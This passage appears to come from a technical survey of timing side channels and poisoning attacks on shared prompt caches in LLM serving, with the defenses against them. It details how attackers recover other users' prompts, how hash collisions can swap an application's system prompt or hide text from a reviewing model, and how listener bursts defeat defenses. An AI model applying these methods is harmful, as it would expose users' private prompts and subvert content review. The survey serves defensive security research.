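The number of guesses behind these averages varied widely. More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands and raised the average. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses when the attacker had no background knowledge and 24 when they had some. In a template that asked for diet and exercise plans, 60 guesses revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height. The counts leave out the filler requests that made the order of replies readable, and the tests had only one simulated user,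 so an attack on a busy service would take more requests.

A larger match unit hinders the attacker less than the formula suggests. Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares text only in units of one to four tokens. They used the error rates from their timing tests and allowed at most 80 guesses per unit.

| Tokens that must match together | Share of tokens recovered | Requests per token |
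|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5 percent | 215 |
| 2 | 81.0 percent | 287 |
| 3 | 67.5 percent | 337 |
| 4 | 49.0 percent | 471 |

By the formula, going from one token to four would multiply the number of requests per token by about 10¹⁵ with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. In the simulation, the number roughly doubled. A match of four tokens saves more time than a match of one, so the attacker needed fewer timings per guess. The limit of 80 guesses also kept the number of requests down, but the attacker failed on half of the tokens, as the second column shows.

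Long blocks still make guessing harder when the text is free-form. Suppose the attacker's model ranks the right token first 70 percent of the time, independently for each token. Its best guess for a block of 16 tokens is right about once in 300 attempts, and for a block of 64 about once in eight billion. For a random access key, the model can't predict the tokens, so the formula holds.

A simple model can guess better than a more elaborate one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters recovered nothing within the time and request limits, while a simple statistical classifier had the best result for complete forms. The fine-tuned model needed too many attempts because its guesses varied so much.

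Private details in real prompts are often guessable. Pennas and colleagues searched four public collections of prompts with software that detects personal information. It flagged 19 to 27 percent of the prompts in three collections of chats and assistant logs, and 76 percent in a collection of training instructions. BERT, a language model much smaller and older than current ones, then recovered the hidden details in 23 to 53 percent of cases. These figures are only a rough guide because the software also counts the names of public figures, and BERT can use the text on both sides of a gap, while an attacker using a prefix cache may know only the text before it.

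### An account instead of a shared machine

To attack merged memory, an attacker had to run code or store data on the victim's computer, and the first attacks on compression required observing the victim's traffic. With prompt caching, the provider itself puts attacker and victim on the same servers, because any customer can send prompts and the service runs them alongside everyone else's.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial providers to find out how widely they shared their caches. One account sent a random 5,000-token prompt, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent. They compared response times for 250 of these second prompts and 250 fresh prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared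 at least one model's cache among all customers.

These results are now out of date, because Gu and colleagues reported them to the providers in October 2024 and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations. OpenAI fixed an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for searching. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models, the audit had found sharing only within an organization, as both companies documented. Song and colleagues measured faster responses to repeated prompts at seven of 11 services in August 2024. They did not compare separate accounts, so their survey shows which services cached prompts but not whether accounts shared the caches.

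The audit also found that detection was fairly stable when the matching text was longer than about 1,000 tokens, but became no better than chance as the text got short. For OpenAI's embedding model, the first account had to send its prompt 25 times before the second could detect it, perhaps because the service spread requests over several servers with separate caches. Services that send similar prompts to the same server to get more cache hits also remove this obstacle for attackers.

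Some services reported the saving directly, which makes timing unnecessary. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from the cache. Gu and colleagues found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, but used the reported number to confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. If users had shared that cache, an attacker could have used the number to test, without noise, whether another user had sent the same prefix, much as Dropbox's reply showed that it already had a file. More than half of the services also revealed their own processing time, often in undocumented parts of the response, which lets an attacker avoid the variation in network delay.

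An attacker may need only an account with an application that uses the model service. Song and colleagues built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's service that sent all its users' documents through one developer account, as such applications typically do. One user could then test whether another had submitted a particular document. With 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, the test was right 89 percent of the time, with 5 percent false alarms. DeepSeek's separation of accounts did not help, because all the users' requests came from the same account.

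Gu and colleagues found that prefix caching can leak information about the model itself, with no second customer involved. Two prompts with the same beginning and different endings can share cached work only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones. They detected this sharing in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and inferred that it has this one-directional design, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

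### Minutes instead of months

Dropbox kept deleted files for more than six months, so an attacker had plenty of time to test for them. With a prompt cache, the attacker has between about five minutes and 24 hours, or less if the service needs the memory sooner.

At 5,000 requests a minute and one request per guess, an account can make 25,000 guesses in five minutes, enough to try every four-digit code, and 7.2 million in a day. Trying all 10⁸ values of an eight-digit account number would take almost 14 days, and the cache entry would be gone by then. But an attacker with more accounts can guess faster, and the entry stays in the cache if the victim keeps using the same text.

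A prefix cache can fill up before an attacker runs out of time. In Zheng and colleagues' limited test, the method that worked best on complete forms added about 37 tokens to the cache with each attempt. At that rate, 6,800 guesses would fill their 250,000-token cache and start to push out the entry the attacker was looking for. Other users' requests limited PromptPeek in the same way. The length of the prompts it recovered stayed steady up to about 200 simulated users and then fell sharply. A provider that moves old entries to cheaper storage saves more computation but also gives the attacker more time.

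### False matches and damaged entries

Flip Feng Shui used a shared memory page to change another virtual machine's data. The attack needed a defective memory chip because the hypervisor compared pages byte by byte and merged only identical ones. A block cache such as vLLM's compares only the keys, so its safety depends on how hard it is to find two texts with the same key.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Cache Me, Catch You* that deliberate collisions between cache keys were practical. vLLM, LMDeploy, AIBrix, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI all computed their keys with fast hash functions that were not designed to resist such collisions. SGLang was not exposed, because it looks up prompts in its radix tree instead of hashing them. In every trial, a search of about 30 minutes on two processor cores produced a text that vLLM wrongly matched to a block of another prompt. An attacker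 could use such a text to replace an application's system prompt with their own instructions for every user who shared the cache, for less than a dollar.

A collision can also hide text from a model that reviews content. If a forbidden passage has the same key as a harmless block already in the cache, the model uses the harmless block and never processes the passage. vLLM had a related flaw with images. It computed their keys from the raw pixel data without the dimensions or color palette, so two pictures that look different could have the same key.

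vLLM and AIBrix have since adopted fixes that Wu, Ying and colleagues proposed, which include stronger hash functions and a random value mixed into the hash. The random value stops an attacker from searching for collisions on their own computer. vLLM's current default, SHA-256, has no known collisions, so the attack now concerns older installations and engines that still use fast hashes.

The design of the keys prevents another kind of poisoning. The tensors for a passage depend on the text before it, so an attacker can influence them by sending the passage after a carefully chosen opening. In a prefix cache, only a prompt with the same opening can reuse those tensors. *HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack on caches that reuse a passage in any position. In these caches, the attacker's tensors for a common passage can be reused in another user's prompt and steer the answer, even though the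 passage's text matches exactly and the hash works correctly.

Hardware faults could still damage a genuine entry. vLLM computes a key from the tokens, not the stored tensors, so a flipped bit in a tensor would leave the key unchanged. Every later hit would reuse the damaged block until the engine evicted it. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) address this counterpart to Flip Feng Shui in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, and *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) continues the subject from changed tokens to failed tasks. Sharing in Flip Feng Shui put the victim's data into a weak memory location that the attacker had found, whereas sharing in a prompt cache would spread one fault to everyone whose prompt starts the same way.

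An ordinary prompt cache does not share Dropbox's flaw of accepting a hash as proof that a customer had a file. A language model service receives the whole prompt and computes the keys itself, so a stolen key is useless without the text. A match returns no stored text, only a faster answer to a prompt the sender already had. The flaw could return if a service let customers refer to a stored prompt by its hash or another identifier instead of sending it. They could then ask the model to repeat a prompt they had never seen, unless the service checked that it was theirs.

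## Deciding whose prompts may share a cache

The operator of a prompt cache must first decide which customers' prompts may match one another. After the attacks on merged memory, most vendors let pages merge only if they had the same owner, and most language model services now apply a similar rule to prompts. The owner of a prompt is harder to identify than the owner of a memory page, because a prompt often passes through another company's software before reaching the cache.

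### A salt in the first key

vLLM lets each request carry a salt s and hashes it into the key of the prompt's first block, which becomes

h₀ = H(s, tokens of block 0).

The formula for later blocks stays the same, but because the keys form a chain, a different salt changes all of them, just as a different first word would. If two customers send the same 2,000 tokens with different salts, vLLM stores them under two sets of 125 keys with no key in common, so neither customer can hit the other's blocks.

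Sun and Xiao conclude that using a separate salt for each account leaks nothing about the cached text, provided the attacker is not using the victim's account and the victim's visible behavior does not depend on the text. If the victim's answers are longer for some texts, for example, their length can reveal the text even with separate salts.

vLLM's documentation presents the salt as a defense against a timing attack reported in 2025, as Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces the report. Its tests used a 70-billion-parameter model and blocks of two tokens. With eight matching tokens, a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss 99 percent of the time. With one matching token the figure was 57 percent, little better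 than a coin flip.

VMware's salt works on the same principle, but VMware gives every machine its own salt by default. vLLM uses none unless the request includes one, so by default all customers share the cache. A VMware administrator sets the salt on the host, where no tenant can change it, while vLLM's salt arrives with each request. If the operator lets customers choose it, anyone who learns another customer's salt can join that customer's cache, much as a leaked convergence secret exposes a Tahoe-LAFS group. The operator should therefore set the salt and discard any the customer sends. Setting the salt per request also lets the operator limit sharing to a company, a team, a user or a single conversation.

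### Where commercial services draw the boundary

Customers who rent a model from a provider can't choose the salt, so they depend on the provider's rule. In October 2026, Sun and Xiao found that commercial services limited sharing to an organization, a workspace or an account. Fireworks AI, one of these services, gave timing attacks as the reason. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by August 2026.

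| Service | Who shares a cache | How a customer gets a second cache |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone in an organization | Ask OpenAI to create another organization |
| Anthropic, directly and on two partner platforms | Everyone in a workspace | Create another workspace, up to 100 per organization |
| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Everyone in an organization | Use another organization |

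Google limits Gemini's caches to a project, but not every service separates its customers. Song, Cao and colleagues mention an unnamed commercial service whose documentation describes one cache for its whole fleet, with no isolation between accounts.

Providers also differ in which prompts they store. OpenAI caches any prompt that is long enough, while Anthropic caches a prompt only if the request asks for it, so fewer of its customers' requests are exposed.

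Sun, Cai and colleagues tested three unnamed providers directly. At the first, they varied the account and an optional request field that influences caching. Requests hit each other's cache entries in all five trials when both matched, and in none of five when either differed. The second provider kept each workspace's cache separate. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier shared cached text, but the researchers did not test whether different identifiers would have separated them.

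### Many users behind one account

A provider account is too broad a boundary for cache sharing when its owner serves many people through it, as the server process was in the remote attacks on memory deduplication.

Relays, also called gateways, are the clearest case. A relay sells access to many providers' models through one interface. Its customers log in to the relay, and the relay logs in to the provider with its own credentials, so the provider sees all the customers as one organization.

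In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenRouter, a large relay, between November 12 and December 8, 2025. Fahey followed the audit by Gu and colleagues, using random prompts of 4,096 tokens, and also counted the cached tokens that some providers report. The test was run 250 times for each setup, with one model from each of three providers.

| Provider | Two accounts at the provider | Two OpenRouter accounts | Two OpenRouter accounts using their own provider keys |
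|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | All requests reported cached tokens | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Hits 42 milliseconds faster on average | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8 percent of requests reported cached tokens | No sharing found |

The OpenAI result is the weakest and falls below the threshold Fahey had set for counting such reports as detection. But the prompts were random, so even a few hits mean that the two accounts' caches were not fully separate.

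Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. In the summer of 2026, Sun, Cai and colleagues still found it there with a four-request test.

1. Bob sends a new random prompt through the relay.
2. Alice, another customer of the relay, sends the same prompt.
3. Bob sends it again.
4. Alice sends an unrelated random prompt.

Each response reports how many tokens came from the cache. The second reports a hit only if the relay's customers share a cache. The third reports a hit either way, which confirms that the provider stored the prompt. The fourth request guards against a service that reports cached tokens for every prompt.

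The test covered OpenRouter's most-used closed models in the week to August 1, 2026. Of 28 models, 12 had at least one route on which one account could read another's cache entries, and these 12 carried 33.7 percent of the traffic to all 28. One model tested negative, 11 gave inconclusive results and four went untested. All tests used the same pair of accounts, so the results show that the problem is common among popular models but don't measure the share of requests it affects.

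Companies can also run their own relay with open-source software. Sun, Cai and colleagues examined five such programs, including LiteLLM and NewAPI. None ties a customer to a particular provider credential by default, though operators can configure all five to do so. When two customers shared a credential, all five programs let one read the other's cache entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of the five choose a credential anew for every request, so buying more credentials only spreads each customer's text over more caches.

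An attacker on a relay often knows the text that comes before the private part of a prompt. Coding assistants start each request with long instructions that anyone can look up. Sun, Cai and colleagues collected 17 sets of these instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with 1,559 to 8,794 fixed tokens, more than the 1,024 that some providers require before they cache a prompt.

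An attack on one relay route went beyond membership tests and recovered an eight-word secret, with each word chosen from four known words. The route reported the number of cached tokens in steps of one, so a correct guess raised the count by one. To keep earlier guesses from confusing the result, the attacker sent every guess a second time behind a different opening that the victim had never used. The attacker's own cache entries were the same behind both openings, so any difference between the counts had to come from the victim.

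The attack took 128 requests, but the secret held only 16 bits. The researchers estimated that a phrase of 12 words from the 2,048-word list that cryptocurrency wallets use would take about 136,000 requests. They found no route stable enough to extract arbitrary text.

### Passing the boundary down

Providers don't offer enough accounts for a relay to give each customer its own. Suppose a relay spreads 10,000 customers evenly over Anthropic's 100 workspaces. Two random customers then have about a 1 percent chance of sharing a cache, but every customer still shares one with 99 others. If the relay assigns workspaces at random, an attacker who opens 500 accounts with the relay will have accounts in about 99 of the 100 workspaces.

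The relay knows its own customers, so it can compute a salt for each. Sun, Cai and colleagues suggest hashing the customer's identity with a key that only the relay holds, so that no customer can produce another's salt. They modified NewAPI to put this salt into a caching field of the requests it sends to OpenAI. Before the change, one customer hit another's cache entries in all three trials. The change reduced that number to zero, and customers still hit their own entries every time.

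This result depends on behavior that OpenAI has not promised. Its documentation describes the field as a way to route similar requests to the same server, not as access control. Fahey points out that two customers with different values can still end up on the same server. None of the providers that Sun, Cai and colleagues measured offered guaranteed separation to relays.

Even a guaranteed field would fail if software along the way dropped or replaced it. In one test, requests passed through two relays, and the second replaced the customer's value with its own, which restored the sharing. Another relay program kept customers apart for Grok models but not for OpenAI-style requests. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept an isolation key from whichever layer can identify the boundary and use it as the salt. For a company's internal assistant, that layer might be the login system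 that records each employee's department.

### Shared storage that ignores the salt

The salt can also be lost after a request reaches the provider. A large service runs its engine on many servers, each with its own cache. Many services add a shared storage layer, such as LMCache or Mooncake, from which any server can fetch tensors that another has computed. This layer computes its own keys, which may omit the salt.

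Song, Cao and colleagues read the code of three connectors that link vLLM to shared storage. All three build their keys from the tokens, the model's name and a few technical settings, but not the salt. When Alice sends Bob's prompt with a different salt, vLLM correctly finds no match in its own cache. It then checks the shared storage, which returns Bob's tensors.

They confirmed the flaw by running two of the connectors. An attacker who timed 100 candidate prompts identified the victim's 93 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance, and did so every time with ten or fewer candidates. Heavy load on the storage layer hid the timing signal, while a faster connection to that layer strengthened it. SGLang 0.5.8.post1 had the same flaw, but version 0.5.20 keeps the salt in both places.

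The connectors also leave out which adapter a request uses. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes a model for one task or customer, and the same text produces different tensors under different adapters. In one test, a model that received tensors from the wrong adapter classified 64 percent of short reviews correctly instead of 94 percent. An operator might notice these wrong answers, but would have to test for a missing salt because it doesn't change any answers.

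Repairing the keys takes some care because the part of vLLM that looks up stored tensors has access to the salt, but the part that writes new ones may not. If only the lookup used the salt, the two keys would never match, and the storage layer would stop producing hits without reporting an error. Song, Cao and colleagues passed the salt and the adapter's identity to both parts, which changed the response time of a hit by at most 0.34 milliseconds.

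### What separate caches cost

Giving each customer a separate cache eliminates all cache hits between customers. How many hits this eliminates depends on what people use the service for. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured reuse in three public collections of prompts.

| Collection | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
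|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT V3 | 7.06 percent | 25.49 percent |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.47 percent | 9.45 percent |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0 percent | 63.10 percent |

If the two rates add up to the total, 78 percent of reuse is between users in the first collection, 23 percent in the second and all of it in the third. Giving each user a separate cache removes little reuse from long conversations, which repeat their own earlier turns, but nearly all of it from short tasks that start with the same instructions. A provider's real traffic may differ from all three collections.

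The effect on speed varies just as much. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separate caches raised the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. In long conversations with larger models, the increase was 50 percent for Qwen3-235B and 118 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase of up to 14 times for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. That is close to the worst case, since a prompt can slow down that much only if nearly all of it would have been cached.

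Separate caches also use more memory. At roughly one megabyte per token, 5,000 tokens of instructions take up about five gigabytes. A hundred customers with different salts need a hundred copies, which push other useful entries out of the cache.

Customers may also pay for the lost cache hits. Sun, Cai and colleagues assumed that a token read from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price and a newly stored one costs 1.25 times the normal price. A conversation might start with 5,000 tokens of public instructions and add 500 private tokens in each of two requests. If the instructions are already in a shared cache, the input for both requests costs the same as 2,300 tokens at the normal price. With a separate cache, the first request has to store the instructions again, and the total rises to 8,050 tokens, 3.5 times as much.

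In a larger-scale estimate that replayed 5,713 requests from 3,000 real conversations, each preceded by instructions from public coding assistants, giving each customer a separate cache cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing one cache among all customers. The conversations averaged fewer than two requests, so customers had few chances to reuse what they had paid to store. Separate caches should cost less in applications where each customer sends many requests.

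### Sharing only the public opening

Much of this loss comes from text that nobody needs to protect. An operator can avoid it by adding the salt later in the prompt. If block p is the first that contains private text, its key becomes

hₚ = H(hₚ₋₁, s, tokens of block p).

Adding the salt at p lets all customers share the earlier blocks and makes the key of every block from p onward depend on the customer. According to Sun and Xiao, Addagada's KVGov can add the salt where a request leaves a shared template.

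In the replay by Sun, Cai and colleagues, this split raised the cost by only 1.7 to 2.5 percent over a fully shared cache, and no account could read another's private text. The operator has to register each public template in advance and treat everything else as private, including retrieved documents, tool output and instructions written for one user. The split must also fall on a block boundary, so a block that contains both public and private tokens has to carry the salt. Otherwise, an outsider could test for the private tokens in it.

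A relay that can't change the provider's keys could insert a random marker for each customer into the prompt, right after the public part. Cache keys depend on the text, so the marker works as a salt at any provider. It takes up 17 to 24 tokens, which the model reads with the rest of the prompt. In local tests by Sun, Cai and colleagues, two versions of the marker reduced the number of tasks a model completed from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. They found no such loss in a small trial with a commercial model.

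An outsider can still test whether a registered template is in use. This is harmless for a coding assistant whose instructions are published. A company that keeps its system prompt secret should not register it as public, because an outsider could use the test to confirm that a leaked copy is genuine.

### Letting a detector choose what to share

Some systems also let customers share cached parts of each other's prompts if a program judges those parts harmless. Like the filters that keep secrets out of web compression, such a program has difficulty recognizing every secret.

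SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, marks every new block as private to the customer who sent it. It then checks the text in the background, without delaying the answer. Pattern rules look for items such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a language model with one billion parameters judges what the rules miss. If this model is unsure, the service's own large model reads the block along with the recent conversation. SafeKV shares the block with other customers only if the block passes.

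In the long-conversation tests, separate caches added 50 percent to the delay for Qwen3-235B and 118 percent for DeepSeek-R1, while SafeKV added 12 percent and 34 percent. Across all workloads, the service processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second with SafeKV as with separate caches. However, when all users had the same 8,192-token system prompt, SafeKV was slightly slower than sharing only that prompt.

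The protection depends on the detector's accuracy. On ordinary test prompts, the rules alone were right 37 to 39 percent of the time and the small model about 97 percent. On longer prompts, where context decided whether something was private, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50 percent. The large model, DeepSeek-R1, raised this to more than 90 percent, but it checks fewer than 8 percent of requests. If the small model wrongly labels a private block as not private with high confidence, the large model never checks it.

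As a backstop, SafeKV monitors each shared block and divides the number of users who hit it by the number of hits. The paper gives two versions of the rule for when SafeKV stops sharing a block, one when this ratio rises suddenly and the other when it stays low. The second version would never catch an attacker who sends every probe from a new account, because that keeps the ratio at its maximum of 1. Under either version, the monitor acts only after a probe, and Sun and Xiao showed that one probe can be enough.

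CachePrune, from a group that includes several of the researchers who built PromptPeek, removes only the sensitive words and shares the text around them. The group found that users had written 8.8 percent of the text in a collection of search-based prompts, and that a detector of personal information flagged 2.3 percent of what they wrote. In an ordinary block cache, a single private word prevents its whole block and every later block from being shared. CachePrune instead stores the stretches of text between private words, whatever their length, and can reuse them at any position in a later prompt.

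CachePrune shortened the time to first token by up to a factor of 4.5 compared with no sharing between users. Even with the privacy filter off, it had a 44 percent higher hit rate than earlier methods, so some of its advantage comes from more flexible matching and not from the choice of what to share.

Someone who recovers the shared stretches may be able to guess the missing words from context. In the *CachePrune* paper's tests, such an attack recovered 2.2 percent of the missing words exactly and 6.4 percent in meaning. Because CachePrune reuses text at any position, it also lacks the protection that chained keys give a prefix cache.

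Harmless text can also be revealing because of who requested it. Many applications search a collection of documents and add the best match to the user's prompt. The documents may be public, but the choice among them depends on the user's private question. Sun and Xiao set up such an application with Wikipedia articles and tried to identify which of four passages it had retrieved for the victim. Their attack was right 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent at half load, compared with 25 percent by chance. They assumed the attacker knew when the victim asked the question. A detector that looks for names and account numbers would allow all four passages to be shared.

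### Reacting to suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer first sent each block, without inspecting the text. When a second customer hits the block, CacheSolidarity serves the hit as usual but flags the block and cuts later hits short at that point. It is designed to switch this protection on only when hits and misses differ enough in timing for an attacker to tell them apart. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 percent more reuse and 30 percent lower latency than with separate caches.

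The first cache hit remains visible under CacheSolidarity, and one hit is enough for a membership test. Sun and Xiao ran the system with its protection always on and detected the first hit from another account with an advantage of about 0.98.

CacheSolidarity added its flags to stop one leak, but an attacker can also use them to learn what other customers have sent. Suppose Alice sends a candidate text from one account and waits. If Bob sends the same text, his request is the first from another customer to hit her blocks, so CacheSolidarity flags them. When Alice sends the text again from a second account, she gets a shorter hit than she would have if Bob had sent something else. Sun and Xiao read such flags with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

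Switching the protection off under load is also risky if the switch depends on the probe's own delay, because the protection could turn off while the requests queued behind the probe still reveal the hit. Sun and Xiao could not test this because the published code does not include the switch.

### Sharing only what many customers send

A service could also share a cached text between accounts only after a secret random number of them have sent it, as Harnik and colleagues proposed for files in cloud storage. If that number is equally likely to be any of 20 values, a single probe gives an attacker an advantage of about 5 percent, the same as in cloud storage.

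Sun and Xiao describe how an attacker with several accounts gets around this. If the highest possible threshold is 21, the attacker sends the candidate text from 21 accounts, so the service shares it whatever the secret threshold is. If the victim later sends the same text, the request hits the cache, and the attacker's requests queued behind it finish sooner.

The attacker has to know when the victim will send the request, which limits the attack to situations such as a scheduled job or an application whose activity is visible from outside. Cloud storage was not exposed in the same way, because Alice could fill up the threshold for Bob's letter but could not see whether he uploaded it, whereas customers of a language model service wait in the same queue. Higher thresholds force the attacker to open more accounts, but they don't solve the problem, and they make more honest customers wait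 for a full computation.

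## Hiding hits while keeping one shared cache

Separate caches make the service repeat work it has already done for another customer. A provider can instead keep one shared cache and delay the answers that come from it, so that a hit looks like a miss. Gu and colleagues, who audited commercial services, suggested this and noted that the provider would still save computing time. VUsion had already done much the same for merged memory pages. The difficulty for language models is that a hit also changes the timing of other requests.

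### What the attacker must not notice

Sun and Xiao judge a defense by comparing two worlds. In the hit world, the victim sends the text that the attacker will later test. In the miss world, the victim sends random text of the same length, with everything else equal. The defense succeeds if everything the attacker observes afterwards has the same probability distribution in both worlds, a requirement security researchers call noninterference. The observations cover the arrival time and content of every token in all the attacker's later requests, the reported number of cached tokens, the bills and any refusals. If the distributions differ, the distance between them equals the advantage of the best possible test.

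The requirement covers all the attacker's accounts together, because a defense that hid hits only from the account that caused them would fail against someone with two accounts. The attacker has only a few ordinary accounts, stays within their rate limits and knows nothing about other customers' traffic.

Hiding hits, like using separate salts, protects the text only if the attacker doesn't use the victim's account and the victim's own behavior doesn't reveal the text. Sun and Xiao therefore assume that the victim's answers have a fixed length and that the victim's later requests don't depend on what the answers say.

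Sun and Xiao list four places where the time and memory saved by a hit can surface.

| Place | What changes | What a customer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The request that hits | It finishes sooner and may cost less | Its own delay and bill |
| Requests queued behind it | They start and finish earlier | The delay of other requests |
| Shared memory and records | Other cached text stays longer, and a defense's own records change | Whether the customer's own text is still cached |
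| Hardware | The processor rests, then runs faster | The delay of later requests |

Delaying the request that hits deals only with the first row.

### How a hit moves the queue

Serving engines process requests in steps. In each step, the scheduler takes tokens from the waiting requests, normally in order of arrival, up to a limit called the step budget. On an L40S processor, vLLM's default budget is 2,048 tokens. The next step starts as soon as the last one ends, if work is waiting. Sun and Xiao checked ten engines and found that all schedule in steps and serve requests in order of arrival by default.

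If a request hits the cache for 1,024 tokens, the engine skips them, and every token queued behind that request moves forward 1,024 places. Each request behind it therefore finishes earlier by the full time saved. On an idle vLLM server, all 16 requests queued behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

An attacker can therefore send a probe, follow it with more requests, called listeners, and ignore the probe's response. The listeners contain fresh random text, so they never hit the cache.

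Even a tiny hit can shift a listener's timing by a whole step. For example, an attacker can send a 16-token candidate text followed by 48 fresh tokens, then a listener of 2,000 tokens. If the candidate is cached, the engine has 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens to compute, which exactly fill one step. Otherwise it has 2,064, and the listener's last 16 tokens wait for the next step. Sun and Xiao ran this attack on an idle server with four requests, using the first as a timing reference. The listener's answer came about 153 milliseconds after the reference answer when the candidate was cached and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it when it was not. For hits of 16 to 2,048 tokens, the attack's advantage was 0.985 to 0.989.

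### Counting steps on a busy server

Other customers' requests make absolute times unreliable on a busy server, so the attacker counts steps instead. The attacker sends a burst made up of a group of listener requests, the probe, and a second group of listeners. Each listener asks for one token of output. Listeners that finish in the same step get their answers together, which shows the attacker how many of their own tokens each step held. The attacker uses the first group to predict where the later steps should end. If the engine had to compute the candidate text, the steps after the probe end earlier in the list of listeners than they would after a hit. Waiting in the queue delays all the answers but does not change how they are grouped.

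A reading took 20 requests for a text of 4,096 tokens, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens. Shorter texts need shorter listeners, so it takes more listeners to fill each step.

The main condition is that no other customer's request enters the queue during the burst. If such requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and the burst occupies w seconds, the chance of this is

e^(−λw).

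With other requests arriving at 2.27 per second, half the test server's capacity, the 1,024-token test occupied the queue for about 0.1 seconds and had an 80 percent chance of an undisturbed reading. Disturbed readings are often still correct. If the provider enforces its rate limits over each second, sending the burst requires either a limit of about 3,000 requests a minute or a few accounts with lower limits.

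A provider could look for bursts of requests that each ask for a one-token answer, but an honest customer classifying long documents sends the same kind of burst. An attacker who copies that pattern differs from the honest customer only in what the documents contain.

Sun and Xiao used this method to reach the advantage of at least 0.98 on replayed traffic, for texts of 256 tokens or more at up to half of one server's capacity. In an earlier run, the advantage on 256-token texts was only 0.50 to 0.94, because the burst ended too soon and the last step was not full. They corrected the design, collected new data, and then repeated the test with every setting fixed in advance.

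The probe's own delay was nearly useless under the same conditions, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, found the same loss of signal after adding artificial traffic to a vLLM server already serving real users. With no added traffic, a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss 65 percent of the time. When added requests overlapped about 61 percent of the probe's running time, the figure fell to 53 percent, close to chance. Abu Bakar does not claim that a busy server is a defense, and the listener results are a strong reason not to treat it as one.

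### Where the queue test stops working

In Sun and Xiao's tests, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 at three quarters of capacity. The readings remained accurate, but the server had often evicted the victim's text before the probe arrived, in up to 32 percent of trials when memory was nearly full. A provider that guarantees to keep cached text for a certain time removes this obstacle for the attacker. At 90 percent of capacity, the attacker's requests and the other traffic together overloaded the server.

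Larger services run several copies of the engine, called instances, each with its own queue and cache. The results then depend on how the service assigns requests to instances.

| Setup | Length of text | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four instances, same routing | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
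| Two instances, requests assigned in turn | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four instances, requests assigned in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four instances, assigned in turn, one probe for each | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| One instance on a faster H100 processor | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two processors | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Assigning requests to instances in turn weakens the attack because a probe often lands on an instance that has not processed the victim's text. Honest customers who send the same text miss the cache just as often, so the cache's savings fall at the same rate as the attacker's signal.

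A larger step budget makes short texts harder to detect, because the attacker has to fill bigger steps. On processors where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens, the attacker's advantage was 0.14 to 0.45 for 1,024-token texts and 0.75 to 0.93 for texts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens.

These experiments included no commercial services. In a follow-up, *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested whether listeners on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services could detect someone else's work. In each trial, one requester sent either a fresh prompt of about 100,000 tokens or more, or a prompt of 64 tokens. Four listeners went just before it and 16 just after. If the long prompt delayed the later listeners, a cache hit that saved that much work could shorten their wait.

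The listeners found nothing beyond measurement noise. The requester's own delay distinguished long prompts from short ones with an advantage of 0.76 to above 0.99, so the test could have detected an effect.

| Service | Long prompt | Upper limit, one listener | Upper limit, whole burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,000 tokens | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,000 tokens | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Gemini | 98,000 tokens | 0.035 | 0.148 |

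A hit can change what listeners observe by at most the sum of two such effects, one for the request when it hits and one for the same request when it misses. The single-listener results therefore limit the advantage to 0.074, but the burst results limit it only to about 0.30. The queue attack looks unpromising on these three services, though the tests covered only one small model from each company and certain listener placements. A company that runs one or two instances for its own customers is much closer to the setting where the attack worked.

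### Random delays on every response

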